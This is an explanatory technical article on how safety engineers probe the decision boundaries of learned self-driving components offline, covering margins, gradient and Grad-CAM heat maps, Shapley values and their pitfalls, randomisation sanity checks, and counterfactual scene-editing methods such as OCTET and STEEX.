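# Offline explanation of decision boundaries in learned driving systems for safety assurance

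## Learned driving components and their decision boundaries

A self-driving car converts readings from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) into steering, throttle and brake commands many times a second. Engineers once wrote most of the rules for this conversion by hand. Neural networks trained on recorded driving or in simulation now do much of this work, and they do many parts of it more accurately. But nobody wrote down the conditions under which such a network switches from driving on to braking, or can read them from its millions of parameters. The network may brake because a pedestrian has stepped off the kerb, but it may also brake because the road is wet, if most of the wet roads in its training data showed cars slowing down.

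Offline explanation methods search recorded or simulated scenes for the conditions under which a learned driving component changes its decision, using as much computing time as the analysis requires. Safety engineers want these explanations so they can argue before release that the car is safe enough and work out what went wrong after a crash.

### The driving stack and its successors

The traditional design is a chain of components called the driving stack. Perception finds and labels objects, lane markings and signs, while localisation works out where the car is. Prediction estimates where other road users will go. The planner chooses the path and speed the car will follow for the next few seconds, and control turns that plan into movements of the wheels and brakes. The systematic review *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024)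 splits planning into choosing a route, choosing a behaviour such as waiting or overtaking, and choosing the exact motion.

Separate components with fixed interfaces make assurance easier because engineers can check one part against its specification and replace it without checking the whole car again. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving*, argue that this approach reaches its limits as the parts begin to feed back into one another. Prediction and planning are the clearest case. The car drives more assertively if the predictor assumes that other drivers will react to the car's plan, and more cautiously if the predictor ignores that plan. Newer designs therefore pass information both ways. At a motorway merge, the predictor may then forecast that a lorry will give way because the car plans to merge, while the planner chooses to merge because the predictor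 forecasts that the lorry will give way. This reasoning is circular even though each value that crosses the interface is permissible.

An end-to-end model replaces most of the chain with one trained network that maps sensor data and the car's own state to a planned trajectory, often with a separate controller behind it. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) compares this design with a modular stack, where errors accumulate downstream but an engineer can find the module where they began. End-to-end training tunes every intermediate step towards the final task, but leaves no separate modules to inspect. Nissan plans to use an end-to-end system from the London company Wayve, but Nissan's technology chief says it is "difficult to peer into it and see how it makes decisions", according to a Reuters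 report republished by Claims Journal as *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans* (2026).

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a driving model built on a language model, so it can write reasons as well as output a trajectory. Alpamayo 2 Super, a VLA from NVIDIA, has 34 billion parameters, but the company compresses it to about 2 billion for use in a car, according to 日経ビジネス電子版's *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026), a Japanese conference report. An explanation of the large model may therefore not apply to the smaller one that drives the car.

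All of these kinds of system run on public roads in late 2026. Tesla and Wayve use end-to-end models, while Waymo combines end-to-end learning with coded rules and maps. The Chinese carmaker XPeng began the full rollout of its second-generation VLA to customers' cars in September, according to Gasgoo's *XPENG Rolls Out Second-Generation VLA Across Its Lineup* (2026).

Most learned driving systems check a network's output before the car acts on it. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a design in which one network fuses sensor data for fast reactions and a vision-language model interprets rare scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside a lane that is physically clear. Both feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories, which a separate validation layer then verifies. NVIDIA's design has an arbitration layer that chooses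 between a trajectory from a conventional stack and one from the reasoning model. The network's output and the car's behaviour can therefore change at different points, and an explanation has to make clear which of the two it describes.

### Boundary, margin and flip

The simplest learned decision is stop or go. Suppose a network takes a scene x and returns a score f(x) between 0 and 1, and the car stops whenever the score reaches a threshold t, say 0.5. The decision boundary is the set of scenes where

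f(x) = t.

A decision boundary separates the inputs that make the car go from those that make it stop, and at the boundary the smallest change in input can switch the decision. A camera image with a million pixels is a single point in a space of at least a million dimensions, and the boundary is a surface running through that space. Nobody can draw such a surface, so explanation methods probe the boundary around particular scenes.

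The distance of a scene from the boundary has two meanings which are easy to confuse. One is the gap in score, |f(x) − t|. The other is the size of the smallest change δ to the scene that closes the gap. For small changes, f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x)·δ, where the gradient ∇f(x) lists how strongly the score responds to each input. The shortest change that reaches the boundary therefore has a length of roughly

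|f(x) − t| / ‖∇f(x)‖.

If a system stops when its score exceeds 0.5, the distance from a stop decision to the boundary is approximately the score's margin above 0.5 divided by the length of the gradient. A decision with a score of 0.9 and a gradient of length 8 is 0.4/8 = 0.05 from the boundary, while one with a score of 0.6 and a gradient of length 0.5 is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 away. The first decision is therefore four times closer to flipping, despite its higher score. The formula holds only for small changes to the input because networks are nonlinear, and the shortest change in pixels is often a faint speckle that no camera would record. For this reason, *Explaining vision-based driving models* (Zablocki, 2025) defines a counterfactual explanation by changes that are both minimal and meaningful.

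Many planners choose among candidates instead of applying a threshold. They score a set of possible trajectories and take the best. Write r1 for the highest score and r2 for the second highest. The margin is

m(x) = r1 − r2,

and the boundary lies where m(x) = 0. Say a car approaches a zebra crossing at dusk, and its planner gives "keep 40 km/h" a score of 0.62 and "brake before the line" 0.57. The margin is 0.05. If the street lamps go out and the scores become 0.58 and 0.60, the car brakes, and the change of light has caused a decision flip. The margin is a distance in the planner's own scoring units. It does not convert into metres, and comparing the margins of two different planners tells an engineer nothing.

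The two best candidate trajectories can differ by only ten centimetres in lateral position, in which case a tie between them is not a useful decision boundary. The problem is worse for end-to-end models, because their output is a continuous trajectory that shifts slightly with every change in the scene. If a leaf on the road lowers the planned speed from 40.0 to 39.7 km/h, the output changes without any meaningful change in the decision.

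Analysts must therefore sort trajectories into named decisions before they can say that a decision has flipped. A rule might label a trajectory "stop" if its speed falls below 0.5 metres per second within the planning period, "yield" if the car reaches the crossing point after the other road user, and "change lane" if the car's centre crosses a lane marking. Then r1 is the best score within the winning decision, and r2 is the best score of any trajectory in a different decision. A model that outputs a single trajectory without scores has no margin, so the analyst can only observe whether the label changed.

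The rules for sorting trajectories into categories also create artefacts. Planned minimum speeds of 0.6 and 0.4 metres per second fall on opposite sides of the "stop" threshold, though a passenger would hardly notice the difference. A report of a flip between categories therefore means little unless it gives the sorting rule and how far the trajectory moved.

The input x usually includes more than one image. XPeng's newest model keeps the previous 30 seconds in memory, according to 孙 (2026), in *小鹏汽车第二代VLA大模型已实现L2至L4能力贯通*. Deleting a cyclist from only the last frame therefore leaves the cyclist in the preceding 30 seconds of input.

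### Four distinctions among explanations

A post-hoc explanation is produced after a model has been trained. For example, an engineer can compute a heat map of the pixels that contributed to a network's braking. A built-in explanation is part of the model's design. Some planners simulate sequences of named manoeuvres, such as "follow" or "overtake", and arrange them in a search tree, so an engineer can trace the branch the planner chose. The written reasons of a vision-language-action (VLA) model are also built in, but they may not match what the network computes. Zablocki lists possible faithfulness problems of this kind for models that drive and explain at once.

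A local explanation covers a single decision in one scene. If the car braked on a particular frame at a junction, the explanation might point to a cyclist at the kerb. A global explanation describes how the model behaves in general, for instance that it brakes for parked vehicles on either side of the road. Kuznietsov and colleagues place explanations of groups of similar scenes, such as all night-time left turns, between the two. The usual mistake is to infer a general rule from a handful of local explanations.

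**Offline or during driving.** Offline, an engineer can rerun one logged approach to a junction ten thousand times overnight, each time with a different object missing. A run-time monitor has to finish before the car acts, on a computer it shares with the driving software. This distinction is separate from the one between post-hoc and built-in methods. For example, the review describes a traffic-sign monitor that uses a post-hoc method while the car drives, computing a heat map and comparing it with a stored map for that type of sign.

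Painting a pedestrian out of the camera image changes the network's input but not the scene. The lidar still detects the pedestrian, and the car ahead still has its brake lights on. If the pedestrian had never been there, the lidar data and the brake lights would be different too. Editing the input therefore shows what the model responds to, but working out how it would behave in a different scene requires a simulator or a causal model of the scene. Open-loop and closed-loop tests differ in a related way. In open-loop tests, the model runs on recorded scenes that its output cannot alter. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) compares this to stepping into a video replay. In closed-loop tests, the surrounding traffic reacts when the car brakes or swerves.

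### Safety cases and the limits of counting

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It starts from a broad claim and breaks it into smaller ones that evidence can support, such as that the car stops for pedestrians at night on urban roads at speeds up to 50 km/h. The operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds and weather for which the claims must hold.

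Some of the hardest safety claims concern hazardous behaviour that occurs without any faulty component. ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, addresses this behaviour and uses the term "triggering condition" for a condition in a scenario that sets it off. For example, low sun behind a white lorry could cause a car not to brake, even though its camera works as built and its network works as trained.

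Freeway roadworks look like a real case. *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on US 101 on 5 November 2026. Waymo had already stopped freeway rides in May after similar entries, filed a software recall covering 3,871 vehicles and resumed in late July. The new incidents caused no collisions or injuries, but California barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways. By then the fleet had driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver, and Waymo reports over ten times fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers have. Figures of that size are good evidence about average risk, but they do not identify what an engineer needs to know to repair the behaviour, which is what in a closure the cars failed to act on (perhaps the spacing of the cones or a missing arrow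 board).

Test passes have the same gap, and also a statistical one. If a car fails a type of test with probability p, it passes n independent runs with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, so a thousand clean runs rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, only failure rates above about one in 333. This bound applies to the road only if the road resembles the test. For example, two planners could both pass all thousand runs of a pedestrian test in which every pedestrian stood on a zebra crossing, even if one brakes for the person and the other for the white stripes. The test results would be identical, but the second planner would not brake for someone crossing where there are no stripes.

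People do not reliably spot such shortcuts by eye. Zablocki describes an experiment with a classifier that judged whether a car could turn right. It was deliberately flawed so that obstacles on both sides of the road influenced its answer. None of the 20 participants who worked without explanations found the flaw.

### What the research covers

Kuznietsov and colleagues searched three databases in September 2023 and kept 84 publications on explainable AI for safe or trustworthy driving. They sorted the methods into five categories.

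| Category | How it works | Driving example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable design | The driving algorithm is simple enough to read | A planner that searches a tree of named manoeuvres | Needs extensive expert knowledge to build |
| Surrogate model | A simple model imitates or predicts a complex one | A random forest that predicts a camera detector's score from facts about the surroundings | Gives no formal safety guarantee |
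| Monitoring | A readable model checks outputs during driving | A decision tree that rates the safety of a lane change | Adds computing load; may miss unsafe actions |
| Auxiliary explanation | The network yields extra information as it runs | An attention map over the camera image | Can look plausible and be wrong |
| Safety validation | A readable method generates hostile traffic for tests | Logical formulas that describe likely failures | Too slow for use on the road |

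There are many methods for explaining camera-based perception but very few for lidar and sensor fusion, although most leading perception systems use lidar. There are hardly any for control. End-to-end models get plenty of attention, but 18 of the 20 papers on them in the review's summary tables offer auxiliary explanations, mostly attention maps, heat maps and generated text. None of the papers on auxiliary explanations tested them on users. According to the review, explanations from attention maps, heat maps and Shapley values (a way of dividing credit for an output among the inputs) are neither consistent nor necessarily correct, and do not suffice for regulators or courts.

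Only five publications in the review fell under safety validation, which it describes as one of the field's most pressing problems. The review includes almost no work on generative models, so it provides little information about vision-language-action models like those XPeng now ships.

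## Scoring the features that contributed to a decision

Attribution gives each input feature a score for how much it contributed to an output. The features can be the pixels of a camera image or a short list of facts about the scenario, such as the gap to the car ahead, the car's speed and the weather. The analyst first has to pick one number to explain. For a stop-or-go network, this is the stop score f(x). For a planner that outputs a trajectory, the analyst has to construct a number, such as the planned speed two seconds ahead or the margin r1 − r2 between the two best decisions. The choice affects the attributions, since a feature that raises the scores for "brake" and "keep going" equally can get a high attribution for the braking score and none for the margin.

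### Heat maps from gradients

Gradient saliency measures how strongly the chosen number responds to each pixel. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) presented the method for image classifiers. The analyst runs the image through the network, then works backwards through the layers to obtain a derivative for every pixel i:

Eᵢ(x) = ∂f(x) / ∂xᵢ.

These derivatives make up the same gradient that gives the approximate distance to a decision boundary. They form a heat map, or saliency map, when laid over the photograph as colours.

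A derivative describes only very small changes. Suppose a cyclist in plain view has pushed the stop score up to 0.99, where it levels off. Making her jacket slightly darker barely alters the score, so her pixels get almost no attribution, even though erasing her would bring the score down to 0.2. A method called Integrated Gradients avoids this by starting from a baseline image x̄, often a black frame, and adding up the gradients on a straight path from there to the real image:

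IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x̄ + α(x − x̄)) / ∂xᵢ dα.

Integrated Gradients attributions sum to f(x) − f(x̄), the full difference in score between the input and the baseline. However, a pixel identical to the baseline always gets zero attribution, so with a black baseline the method can miss the contribution of a black car at night. *TuringPAI* (2026) applies Integrated Gradients to the planned trajectories of two versions of a driving model with seven cameras. The more efficient version tended to concentrate attribution around key objects, with less on sky and buildings, but the pattern varied between cameras and the comparison was by eye.

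Grad-CAM works at a coarser scale. A convolutional network, a common type for images, contains stacks of small grids called feature maps, each of which responds to one kind of pattern, such as wheels or vertical edges. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the feature maps A₁, A₂ and so on from the last convolutional layer and compute how the chosen score y responds to every cell in them. Averaging over the Z cells of map k gives that map a single weight:

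αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y / ∂Aₖ(i, j).

The heat map adds up the weighted feature maps and keeps only the positive values:

H(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i, j)).

If the wheel map has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5 in one cell, and a foliage map has an activation of 3 and a weight of −0.2, the cell scores 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4 and is faintly highlighted. Evidence against braking, such as a green light, disappears from the picture wherever it outweighs the evidence for braking. The grid is also coarse, with 14 × 14 cells in the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues describe. On a camera image 1,400 pixels wide, each cell is 100 pixels wide and can contain a pedestrian, the kerb behind him and a patch of wet road.

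Using one weight for a whole feature map can also make the heat map highlight regions that had no influence on the output. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) trained an image classifier with the connections from the bottom 24 per cent of the picture permanently cut, so nothing in that strip could affect the output. Grad-CAM and most related methods still highlighted objects there, because a feature map that matters at the top of an image is given the same weight at the bottom.

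Driving images show a similar problem. Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe (2025), in *Reliable Explainability of Deep Learning Spatial-Spectral Classifiers for Improved Semantic Segmentation*, examined a network that labels each pixel of a road scene as tarmac, road marking, vegetation, sky or something else. A version of Grad-CAM for such networks marked nearly every pixel as contributing to "road marking". Giving each location its own weight produced a far more sensible map, but the values still did not reliably add up to the network's output, so an engineer cannot compare two networks' maps numerically.

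### Shapley values for scenario features

Safety engineers often want an answer in terms of the scenario, for instance whether the car braked because of the short gap or because of the rain. Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the n features of the scene, and the payoff v(S) is the model's output when only the features in the set S are available. The Shapley value of feature i is

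φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves i out. Imagine the features arriving one at a time. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S arrive before i, so φᵢ is the average change in output when i arrives. The values add up to the difference between the output with all the features and the output with none. An exact calculation needs 2ⁿ outputs, over a million for 20 features, so analysts mostly use approximations such as SHAP, a widely used family of methods.

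Consider a toy planner with three yes-or-no features. L means that a lead car is near, B that its brake lights are on, and C that there is a parked car on the left. The planner computes

s = 0.3L + 0.2B + 0.4LB + 0.2C

and brakes when s ≥ 0.8. The term LB adds 0.4 only when the lead car is near and its brake lights are on. Absent features count as zero.

| Features present | Score s | Decision |
|---|---|---|
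| None | 0 | Go |
| L | 0.3 | Go |
| B | 0.2 | Go |
| C | 0.2 | Go |
| L and B | 0.9 | Brake |
| L and C | 0.5 | Go |
| B and C | 0.4 | Go |
| L, B and C | 1.1 | Brake |

Suppose the car meets a scene with all three features. L raises the score by 0.3 if it is added before B and by 0.7 if it is added after B. Each case occurs in half of the orders, so L's Shapley value is 0.5. B raises the score by 0.2 if it is added before L and by 0.6 if it is added after L, so its value is 0.4. C always raises the score by 0.2. The three values sum to 1.1, the total that the features add to the score.

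Removing the parked car never changes the decision, since every row of the table without C has the same decision as the matching row with C. But an engineer who reads the list would conclude that the parked car is part of the reason the planner braked, with nearly a fifth of the credit.

The same formula can explain the decision instead of the score if v(S) is 1 for "brake" and 0 for "go". The planner switches to braking once both L and B have been added, so whichever is added second is credited with the full 1. Each is added second in half of the orders, so the Shapley values are 0.5 for L, 0.5 for B and 0 for C.

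A feature's contribution to the score therefore doesn't determine whether it can flip the decision, because Shapley values for the score don't depend on the threshold. If an engineer raises the threshold from 0.8 to 1.0, the parked car becomes decisive in this scene, since the score without it is only 0.9, but its Shapley value for the score stays at 0.2.

Explaining the decision fixes this error but can still mislead. A different planner might brake for either a pedestrian or a red light. When both are present, each gets a Shapley value of 0.5, the same as L and B. But removing L or B releases the brakes, while removing the pedestrian changes nothing because the light is still red. Shapley values don't reflect this difference because they average over many combinations of features, whereas a flip depends on one change to the scene the car actually met.

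### Filling in missing features

A baseline of zero works for a parked car, which can be absent, but makes little sense for the gap to the car ahead, since a gap of zero metres is a collision. Analysts therefore usually fill in missing features with values from recorded data and average the model's output over them.

Conditional filling draws the missing values from scenes that match the known ones:

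v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

If the only known feature is rain, the speeds come from rainy drives. Interventional filling keeps the known values fixed and draws the rest, R, without regard to them:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)].

It combines rain with speeds from dry days as well.

Interventional and conditional filling can give different answers for the same planner and scene. Suppose the recordings come from one narrow street where a lead car is always near. The lead car brakes in half of the scenes, and a car is parked on the left in exactly those scenes. The toy planner then brakes in half of the recorded scenes, so for the scene with all three features, the Shapley values divide the 0.5 difference between its output of 1 and its average of 0.5. Interventional filling gives B the whole 0.5 and C nothing. Conditional filling gives B and C 0.25 each, because in these recordings a parked car is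 as good a sign of braking as the brake lights are, even though the planner never needs it. Both methods give L zero because every recorded scene has a lead car, even though removing it would make the planner release the brakes.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, found the same effect in medical data. They left body mass index out of a model that predicts mortality, but conditional Shapley values still assigned it importance because it correlates with features the model uses. In a test on loan data, they changed applicants' features in order of their Shapley values. Predicted risk of default fell far more when they followed the interventional ranking than when they followed the conditional one. They conclude that interventional filling is better for explaining a particular model, and conditional filling for studying the world that produced the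 data. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) criticizes conditional filling more strongly, arguing that it turns correlations into causal effects that do not exist.

An engineer who has to repair a planner will therefore usually want interventional values, but these have two weaknesses. First, computing them involves running the model on impossible scenes. In the toy table, for example, the row with B alone describes lit brake lights with no car attached, and a neural network's response to such an input is little evidence of how it behaves on the road. Second, as *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) points out, intervening only on the model's inputs ignores causal links between the features. Rain may slow the lead car, which shortens the gap and makes the planner brake. If the planner doesn't use rain directly, the gap receives a share of the score and rain receives none.

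Changing the reference data can reverse an attribution's sign, even when the method stays the same. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) uses the score x₁ − x₂² with x₂ = 4, where raising x₂ always lowers the score. If x₂ is spread evenly between 2 and 5 in the reference data, its Shapley value is −3, but if it is spread evenly between 2 and 8, the value is +12. A positive Shapley value for speed therefore doesn't imply that more speed would raise the score.

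*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) illustrates a similar point with a vehicle that turns right at a junction where a sign gives a direction and a distance. If the analyst assumes that the vehicle would follow only the direction when part of the sign was hidden, the direction gets all the credit for the turn. If the analyst instead assumes that either clue would have been enough, the two clues share the credit equally, even though the vehicle makes the same turn.

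### Tests with randomised networks

Most people would accept a heat map that highlights a cyclist, because it looks right. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on the trained network at all. They replaced the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output towards the input, and recomputed the map at each stage. A network with random weights can no longer recognise anything, so a map that explains what the network has learned should change drastically.

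Gradient saliency and Grad-CAM passed. The maps from Guided Backpropagation, a variant of gradient saliency that discards negative gradients during the backward pass, hardly changed, and neither did the maps from its combination with Grad-CAM. Both sets of maps looked strikingly like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that involves no training. With Integrated Gradients, the signs of the values became scrambled almost at once, but the outline of the bird in a test photograph remained visible after several blocks of layers had random weights. In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks to memorise shuffled labels, and Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the image.

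Other methods show the same failure. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) reports that maps from Eigen-CAM and LayerCAM, two relatives of Grad-CAM, still have correlations of 1.000 and 0.920 with their originals after randomisation. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports a rank correlation of about 1.00 for SplitLRP when the last three layers have random weights, though it notes that other researchers have criticised this kind of test.

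*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the randomisation checks necessary but not sufficient. Grad-CAM, for example, passed the tests of Adebayo and colleagues but still highlights the strip that Taimeskhanov and colleagues had disconnected.

Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, ran the randomisation test on driving models. Their maps come from an optimiser rather than plain gradients. The optimiser searches for a small change to the image that shifts the model's output by a set amount, and the map marks the pixels that changed. For a model that predicts the steering angle, the map's rank correlation with the original fell from 1.00 to a low of 0.44 as the weights were randomised, and was 0.56 once all of them were random. The maps therefore depend heavily on what the model learned, but the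 remaining correlation is still large because part of any such map reflects the image itself.

They also ran a more demanding test with a known right answer. They trained one copy of the steering model to steer by a small patch in the corner of the image, whose brightness encoded the correct angle, and another copy to ignore the patch and use the road. They then set the patch on 60 new frames so that both copies agreed equally well with the original model, which meant that checking the outputs alone could not have told them apart. The attribution map for the copy trained on the patch put 3.5 times as much weight there as chance would, compared with 0.7 times for the copy that used the road. This is good evidence that attribution can expose a shortcut, at least one that sits in a fixed corner away from the road.

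However, the results can depend heavily on the choice of method. Safaei and colleagues tested whether driving models use the same evidence in real images as in simulated copies of them by measuring how far the attribution map shifted between the two. They then repeated the measurement with gradient saliency. The two methods' rankings of the cases had a correlation of 0.874 for a network that marks the drivable area, but only 0.128 for the steering model. An engineer reviewing the steering cases with the largest shifts would therefore get a very different list from each method.

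Retraining can also make an attribution obsolete. *Super Agents and Confounders* (Jost, Paparusso and colleagues, 2026) used Shapley values to measure whether each surrounding road user helped or harmed a network's forecast of another vehicle's path. Repeated runs of one trained network gave mostly consistent results. But across five copies with the same design and training data and different random starting points, agreement about which road users helped was close to chance. An attribution from one software release is therefore weak evidence about the next, even if their test scores are the same.

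### Where, but not what

Even a faithful heat map shows only which part of the image affected the decision, not which property of that part. In the toy planner, L and B occupy the same pixels because the brake lights are on the back of the lead car. A heat map would highlight the back of that car whether the planner responded to the car, its lights or both together. The planner's behaviour behind a car with broken brake lights depends on which of these it responds to. The same highlight could also come from the car's colour, its size in the image or the reflection of its lights on the wet road.

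Absent objects are even harder to score, because they have no pixels to highlight. If a car drives into a roadworks closure because an arrow board is missing, the heat map may highlight the cones, the lane markings or the empty lane, none of which explains why the car drove in.

Distinguishing what is in a scene from why it matters to the decision requires information from inside the network. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) gives a planner internal features that people can inspect, then scores how each one affects the selected trajectory. Two of these features respond to the car ahead but at different time steps, a difference that a single highlighted region on an image would hide.

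If the heat map for a braking decision highlights the sky, the network may be using the sky, or the attribution method may be wrong. A sensible map can also mislead, since a faulty method can make a faulty model look sound. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, point out that people cannot confidently tell a flawed model from a flawed explanation by looking. They collected 362 publications on how to evaluate explanations and found no standard procedure.

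### Screening many scenes

Attribution is more useful for choosing which scenes an engineer should review than for explaining any one scene. A fleet may log tens of thousands of braking decisions, so attribution is a useful filter even if many of the scenes it flags are false positives.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, tested this on three end-to-end models (UniAD, BridgeAD and GenAD), using recorded scenes with six camera views. They divided the images into patches and reran each model many times with some patches blanked out. A set of patches scored highly if the planned trajectory stayed close to the original when only those patches remained, and moved far from it when they were missing. The method needs no stop score because it compares trajectories directly.

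The rankings were tested by starting from a blanked-out input and restoring patches in order of importance. With a good ranking, the original trajectory returns after few patches are restored. These rankings scored between 0.77 and 0.78, against 0.59 to 0.74 for RISE, an older method that blanks out regions at random. However, heavily blanked images are unlike anything in the training data, so the scores partly reflect how each model handles unfamiliar inputs.

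Yang and colleagues then reduced each map to three numbers: how widely the attribution spread over all six images, how widely it spread within each image, and how unevenly it was divided among the cameras. They expected a plan that depends on one small area to be fragile. A simple statistical model used the three numbers to rank moments by the risk that the planned path would overlap an obstacle. It ranked a risky moment above a safe one about 77 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Rankings based on the number and layout of objects in the scene did so only 55 to 64 per cent of the time, so the maps contained information beyond how busy the road was.

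In scenes that the statistical model had not encountered, the top tenth of moments it flagged included 40 to 42 per cent of the tenth with the largest trajectory errors, about four times as many as random selection would catch. About six in ten flags were therefore false alarms, and the same share of the worst moments was missed. All of these tests were open-loop. A screen like this can shorten a queue for human review, but the absence of a flag does not show that a scene is safe.

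Scenario features allow a more targeted search. An engineer can compute Shapley values for every logged braking decision and sort the decisions by the credit given to features that shouldn't matter, such as a parked car well clear of the lane. The toy planner's scene would appear on that list because the parked car, C, has a Shapley value of 0.2. Rerunning the planner without the parked car gives a score of 0.9, which is still above the threshold, so the engineer can move on to the next scene.

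## Editing the scene until the decision changes

Editing the image can separate the effect of the car ahead's brake lights from the effect of its distance, which a heat map cannot do. If the decision stays at "stop" when the brake lights are turned off, but becomes "go" when the car is moved ten metres further away, then changing the distance alone is enough to flip this decision, while changing the brake lights alone is not.

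To produce a counterfactual explanation, an optimiser searches for the smallest meaningful change to the image that flips the decision. The engineer then compares the edited image with the original to see what changed.

### The search as an optimisation

The search involves two networks. The first is the decision model M, which the engineer wants to explain. The second is a generator G, which turns a list of numbers z, called a latent code, into an image. Its developers train it on many photographs of roads, so that almost any code produces something that looks like a street. Let x_q be the original image, z_q the code whose image G(z_q) comes closest to it, and y the decision the engineer wants to see instead. The optimiser looks for the code z that minimises

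L_decision(M(G(z)), y) + λ · L_dist(z, z_q).

The first term measures how far M is from deciding y on the generated image. For a classifier it is usually −log p, where p is the probability that M gives to y, so the term is about 2.3 when p is 0.1 and about 0.1 when p is 0.9. The second term grows as the code moves away from z_q, and λ sets the balance between the two. If λ is too large, the optimiser barely changes the image and the decision doesn't flip. If λ is too small, the optimiser may change large parts of the street.

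The search keeps both networks fixed and changes only z, in small steps that follow the gradient of the whole expression back through M and G. The engineer therefore needs access to M's internals, which the supplier of a sealed product may refuse.

An optimiser that changes the pixels directly, without a generator, usually produces an adversarial attack, a faint pattern that flips the decision but that people cannot see. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard version, which repeatedly moves each pixel a small step in the direction that favours the wrong answer and caps the total change. An attack is designed to go unnoticed, so although it solves almost the same equation as a counterfactual, it doesn't give the engineer a change that a person can name. It can show that the network is fragile, but it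 doesn't explain why the car braked.

Searching over latent codes rules out most of these patterns, because the generator can only draw things that resemble its training images. This also limits explanations to what the generator can draw.

### OCTET: a street made of blobs

*OCTET*, by Zemni, Chen and colleagues, uses a generator that composes a street scene from 40 ellipses, or "blobs". Each blob has five numbers for its position, size, shape and rotation, and a longer list, the style vector, for its appearance. A blob vanishes if its size falls to zero or below, so the optimiser can add and remove objects as well as move them. The generator learned to divide scenes into blobs from BDD100K, a collection of 100,000 driving images, without labels for cars or roads. To find out what a blob represents, Zemni and colleagues deleted it and checked which kinds of pixels disappeared. Blob 30, for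 instance, usually draws a car in the middle of the view.

A separate network, the encoder, estimates the blobs from the original photograph. The result is coarse, and the decision model gave the same decision on the photograph and on the encoder's version of it in only 71.5 per cent of cases.

**Refinement.** The optimiser then adjusts the blobs to make the reconstruction more accurate, while keeping them close to the encoder's estimate. It compares the reconstruction with the original image pixel by pixel and by visual similarity. It also compares the decision model's internal features on the two images, so that the reconstruction keeps what mattered to the decision. Adding this last comparison raised the share of reconstructions that kept the original decision from 73.0 to 91.3 per cent.

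**Editing.** Only now does the search for a flip begin. Write φₖ for the five spatial numbers of blob k and ψₖ for its style vector, with a superscript q for their values in the original scene. The distance is

L_dist = Σₖ ( ‖φₖ − φₖ^q‖₁ + ‖ψₖ − ψₖ^q‖₁ ),

where ‖·‖₁ means the sum of absolute differences. This choice favours edits that change a few things and leave the rest alone. Suppose the stop score has to rise by 2, and that one unit of brake-light brightness adds 4 while one unit of closeness adds 1. With absolute differences, the cheapest solution is 0.5 units of brightness and no change in closeness. With squared differences, it is about 0.47 units of brightness and 0.12 of closeness, because the first small step in any direction costs almost nothing. The engineer would then see an image in which both had changed, although one was enough.

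The engineer can also freeze every blob except one, to see how a particular object would have to change for the decision to change. In one scene the car in front seemed to have its brake lights on, but the classifier did not choose "stop". When Zemni and colleagues targeted that car, the decision flipped once the car was closer and its lights were clearer. When they then targeted blobs that were not drawing anything, a second vehicle with lit brake lights appeared, which also flipped the decision to "stop". They call this result unexpected and suggest investigating it. If the second vehicle were in another lane, its brake lights would be a poor reason to stop, and an engineer could test whether brake lights in other lanes change the decision.

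The same search works on a network that marks the drivable area if the target y is an edited map instead of a decision. The edits showed that this network treats a lane behind a broken white line as drivable but not one behind a double yellow line, as an engineer would hope.

OCTET takes about 28 seconds per image and spends 85 per cent of that time on the reconstruction. At that speed, processing ten thousand logged braking decisions would take a little over three days.

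### Restricting what may change

On a crowded street, many different edits could change the decision, and a long list of them would be hard to use. *STEEX*, an earlier method by Jacob, Zablocki and colleagues from the same laboratory, limits the edits by keeping the layout of the scene fixed. A segmentation network first assigns each pixel to one of 20 classes, such as road, car or building. The latent code has one vector per class, and the generator repaints each class inside its existing outline. The edits can change the colour of a traffic light or turn off brake lights, but they cannot move, add or remove objects. Because all the cars share a vector, STEEX tends to repaint every car even when only one affects the decision.

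The engineer can also restrict the edit to chosen object classes. In one scene where the classifier had decided to stop, the unrestricted edit turned the traffic light green and switched off the brake lights of the car ahead. When Jacob and colleagues allowed only the traffic light to change, the decision still flipped to "move forward", even though a stopped car was blocking the way. When they allowed only buildings to change, green gleams on the facades flipped decisions to "move forward" and red gleams flipped them to "stop".

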